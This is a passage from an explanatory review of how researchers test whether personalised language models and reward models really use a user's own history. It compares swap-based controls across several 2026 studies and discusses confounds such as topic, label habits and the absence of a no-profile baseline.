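| Similar user's | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite, matched on content and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

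For new users, only the random swap causes a clear drop. The intervals are still consistent with a small personal benefit, but a developer who ran only the random swap would have reported a benefit of about eight points.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the users' own histories. When they then gave these models the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The substitute histories worked better because the models had trained with them. The models may have learned to use a substitute history to identify the user, or they may have adapted to its content.

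The same could happen with a reward model that sees a user's past choices during training. Testing on new users avoids it.

### Replacing records one at a time

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer control to build better histories. For each new request, the system picks a few records from the user's past, and an unchanged language model then produces the output. Each record pairs a situation with what the user did in it, such as a product review and its star rating. The researchers replace a record with another user's record that matches it in task, situation, relevance to the new request, length and, where possible, date. They deliberately don't match what the other user did.

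A matched record still shows the model what the task looks like and covers a similar subject, but the behaviour should differ. Liu and colleagues tested this on six LaMP tasks, including rating products, writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. They measured how much each history raised the per-token log-probability of the user's actual output compared with no history. The last column is the personal part divided by the total gain of 0.041.

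| Records supplied | Gain over no history | Share that appears personal |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 | |
| Matched, from other users | 0.024 | 41% |
| Random, from other users | 0.012 | 71% |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 88% |

The user's own records are the same in every comparison, but they appear 41% or 88% personal depending on what replaces them. The effects are small in absolute terms. A gain of 0.041 makes each token about 4% more probable, and matched replacement lowered an overall quality index from 100.0 to 99.1.

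The 41% may not apply to ordinary histories, because the system learned to choose records that help more than matched records from other people. The test also left out the 12.5% of records without three good matches. If those were users' most unusual records, leaving them out would make the histories look more generic.

Replacing single records can miss much of a history's effect when its records contain similar information. In the news task, Romanova and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most about half a point, even when the replacements came from a random user. The remaining articles seem to have been enough to keep accuracy nearly the same.

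Liu's team also keeps a bad replacement from inflating the personal part. During training, they count a record's effect as zero if it makes the prediction worse. Suppose the user's own record raises the log-probability by 0.03 and its matched replacement lowers it by 0.02. Simple subtraction gives a personal part of 0.05, but their score gives 0.03. They also give no credit for a personal part unless the whole profile predicts better than no profile.

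### When everyone judges the same material

Researchers can avoid much of the topic problem by choosing what people judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmless answer in the other, and could answer "neutral" in both. Three people judged each pair, and 21 took part in each task.

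Researchers gave a language model between one and eight of an annotator's past judgments and had it predict her judgments of other pairs. In the control, they gave the model another annotator's examples instead but still scored its prediction against the original annotator's answer. Both conditions used the same model, the same pair to predict, and the same number and type of examples. Because the researchers supplied the pairs, the examples shouldn't differ systematically in subject from one annotator to another.

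| Task and number of examples | Person's own examples | Other people's examples | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | −0.2 |
| Harmlessness, 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 4.1 |
| Harmlessness, average | 47.7% | 45.0% | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness, 1 | 49.6% | 45.6% | 4.0 |
| Helpfulness, 8 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 4.2 |
| Helpfulness, average | 51.5% | 47.1% | 4.4 |

Both average differences are statistically significant. He and colleagues say the advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more, which they take as a sign of real personalisation. The advantage followed this pattern for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, where one example gave almost the full advantage.

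Part of the helpfulness result may come from how the researchers set up the predictions. Two annotators rarely answered "neutral" on that task, so the researchers removed this option when predicting from those two people's examples but kept it when predicting from other people's. For these two annotators, the comparison therefore changes the available answers as well as the examples.

A person's own examples may reveal how readily she answers "neutral" rather than what she likes. This habit is stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks among the ten people who did both. The researchers reduced its influence by including equal numbers of neutral and other examples where they could, but the examples still show how different two responses must be before she picks one. Always guessing each person's most common answer did about as well as the language model, which was 1.9 points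 worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, with neither difference significant.

He and colleagues also looked at pairs on which a rater disagreed with the majority. The model matched the rater's answer on 36 to 37% of these. Always predicting the majority's answer would match none, but guessing at random among the three answers would match 33%, so this result adds little evidence of personal taste. Swapping profiles gives better evidence, although it doesn't separate taste from the habit of answering "neutral".

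### A reward model as the judge

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, swapped profiles in the judge's instructions. Their benchmark contains 1,000 requests based on real conversations with a Chinese chatbot. Each request has a profile of seven broad attributes: age, region, education, life stage, device type, how much the person uses the chatbot, and how often they like or dislike its answers. Chatbots answered each request with and without the profile, and a judge compared the two answers.

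A reward model judged the answers. Without the profile in its input, it scored the answer written without one higher in 62.5% of comparisons. Adding the user's true profile to the input lowered this to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points. With a scrambled profile instead, the shift was 57% smaller. About 4.4 points therefore depended on having the right profile, and the other 3.3 points came from having any profile.

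The figures suggest that both the presence of profile text and its match to the user contribute to the shift, although Hong and colleagues attribute it to the match. The 57% is a share of the change in the judge's verdicts and doesn't measure a benefit to users. Even with the true profile, the judge preferred the answers written without a profile.

The right profile accounted for 66% of the shift for users who often gave feedback, usually both likes and dislikes, but only 34% for silent users, who gave none. Silent users are also very common in the data, so if scrambling gives people attributes from other users, a scrambled profile will more often be right about them by chance. That would make their true profile seem less important.

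A separate test used 800 pairs of answers for which real users had shown their preference. Adding the user's profile raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. A placebo profile with no meaningful content changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven attributes changed it by 7.3 points, which shows that the reward model uses the profile's content. But the 7.3 points don't measure how much the true profile helps, because a reversed profile is wrong on every attribute and can do more harm than a typical stranger's.

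### What each replacement holds fixed

The drops in these studies are not comparable, because each replacement changes different things along with the owner.

| Replacement | Topic | Amount of text | Task demonstrations | Scale and label habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random user's history (Romanova and colleagues) | Changes | Same number of articles | None, since the articles come without categories | User's usual categories change |
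| Composite matched on content and category (Romanova and colleagues) | Closely matched | Same number of articles | None | Mix of categories in the history stays the same |
| Other annotators' examples (He and colleagues) | Similar on average | Same number of examples | Kept | Change, apart from the balancing of neutral examples |
| Scrambled profile (Hong and colleagues) | Not part of the profile | Probably similar | None | Change, since the profile includes feedback habits |
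| Matched records (Liu and colleagues) | Closely matched | Closely matched | Kept | Change |

A few solved examples can help a language model do a task no matter which user they come from. If a researcher removes a user's profile instead of replacing it with another user's, the effect of losing these examples will look like the effect of losing personal information.

None of these controls fully accounts for differences in how people use rating scales and labels. In a product-rating task, a stranger's matched records may predict a user's ratings less accurately only because the stranger gives lower ratings in general. A researcher could reduce this problem by choosing a stranger with a similar average rating or a similar rate of neutral answers. Predicting only which of two answers a person prefers also removes differences in average scores, as it did with PEBS.

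Community Alignment would allow a stricter control, because many raters judged the same answers. A researcher could give the model one user's choices on ten shared prompts, then replace them with another rater's choices on the same ten. The prompts and answers would stay the same, and only the choices would differ.

### Why a small drop is ambiguous

A small drop in accuracy can mean that the profile is generic, that the two users are alike, or that the model ignores the profile. Comparing both results with accuracy without a profile helps separate these explanations. If a user's own profile and a stranger's both raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, the model is using something in them. If accuracy is 60% in all three cases, the model may be ignoring both profiles, or they may contain nothing useful.

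Romanova and colleagues found the second pattern on four other LaMP tasks. For example, when the model chose which of two papers an author would cite, it was right 67.1% of the time with the user's own history, 67.0% with a random user's and 67.6% with none. They leave open the possibility that these tasks contain personal information, which the model may have lost when compressing each history into eight short vectors or may not have learned to use.

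In a small trial on tagging films, a user's history seemed to work more like a generic profile. For new users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. But the trial had only one training run and did not include a model trained without histories. As in the news task, hiding the history may have lowered accuracy below what such a model could achieve, so even the generic gain is uncertain.

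A researcher can check whether a model ignores profiles by reversing every choice in a user's history. If the predictions stay the same, the model isn't using the choices. The researcher can check whether users are alike by substituting the profiles of several strangers, including some whose past choices differ strongly from the user's. If accuracy drops only with those dissimilar profiles, the user's profile contains information about taste, but many other people share that taste.

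Even the strict control with shared prompts would often produce only a small drop for this reason. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, their histories of ten choices will differ in only about three, and some of those differences will be noise. Choosing strangers who disagree more would make the test more sensitive, but their histories could mislead the model. The size of the drop would then be a poor measure of how much the user gains from her own profile. To measure that gain, the researcher would still need a comparison with a model trained without profiles.
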